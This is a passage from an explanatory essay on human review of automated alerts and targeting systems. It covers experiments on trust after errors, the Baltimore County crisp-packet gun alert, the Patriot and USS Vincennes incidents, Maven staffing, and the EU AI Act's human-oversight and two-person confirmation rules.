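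Freel and colleagues conclude that timing and severity matter more in the military setting because they found significant differences there and none in the social media setting. But a direct test of whether the pattern differed between the settings was far from significant (p = .58). The joint effect of timing and severity also weakened (p = .08) when they left out the groups that saw no error.

The published results cover trust, not detection, so they do not show whether people who had just seen a severe error got better at catching the next one. Lower trust might make reviewers check more carefully, but it might also make them dismiss correct alarms. The baggage experiments give reason to worry about such dismissals.

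Describing a task as "high-stakes" does not mean participants have much to lose. Everyone in this study earned $12 an hour, whether or not the researchers could use their answers. The cadets received a small course credit for finishing the survey. The missiles in Holbrook and colleagues' threat simulation were also imaginary. Such scenarios can show which mistakes people consider worse, for example killing an ally or letting an enemy go, but they can't reproduce the fear of being blamed.

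Fear of blame could make professionals rely on the system more or less. If a screener dismisses an alarm and the bag turns out to hold a bomb, an inquiry can point to that decision, so accepting every alarm is safer for the screener as well as for the passengers. A soldier who fires because of a wrong label may feel more responsible than one who let an enemy pass. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the outcome was the same. Where accepting the system's verdict means doing nothing, this would favour overreliance.

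Researchers could create modest real stakes by paying people for accuracy and deducting more for a miss than for a false alarm. Covert tests at work come closer to real conditions, because the screener believes the threat may be real and the employer records the result, but they don't reproduce the aftermath of an actual attack or a wrongful arrest.

### When the right answer does not reach the right person

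In most experiments the reviewer's answer is the outcome, but at work the reviewer passes that answer to someone else. In October 2025, a system that scans school cameras for guns raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, over a student with an empty crisp packet. According to the principal's letter to families, the school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming there was no weapon. The principal nevertheless reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Armed officers handcuffed the student and searched him.

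The reviewers had caught the error, so an experiment would have scored them as correct. The failure was in the handover, where the alert and its cancellation did not have the same effect on everyone who could call the police. A laboratory test of that system would need at least three participants, all of whom would receive the alert and perhaps only one of whom would receive the correction.

Decisions made long before an alarm can limit what the reviewer does. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to three deaths. The units' established practice was to favour the automated settings. An operator who follows such a practice is obeying an organisation, not being swayed by a label, so retraining the operator would not remove the cause.

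The opposite failure, rejecting a correct output, has also occurred. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. These cases don't show how often staff follow or reject outputs, because such cases become known only when things go wrong.

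One-person experiments also leave out staffing. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, a system that combines image recognition with other battlefield data, to match the targeting performance of a 2003 unit with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. They also cite a report that US forces used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, cutting some work from hours or days to minutes. If each person now handles far more outputs, the time available to check each one may matter more than any feature of the display.

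### What European law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. For remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face in a crowd, an organisation also may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may lift this rule for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

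These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, July 2026). The two-person rule will not cover software that only checks whether a traveller matches their own passport, and the Act exempts purely military systems. For the military, Kahn and colleagues point to a political declaration, endorsed by nearly 60 countries, that urges states to train personnel to understand their systems and avoid relying on them too much.

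The word "separately" may be the most useful part of Article 14. In Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no verdict accepted about 21% of the hardest false matches. If two such reviewers made unrelated errors, they would both accept only about 4% of these matches. The real figure would be higher, because a close lookalike tends to fool more than one person. It would be higher still if the second reviewer could see the software's and first reviewer's decisions, because the first reviewer's decision would then act as another label beside the faces.
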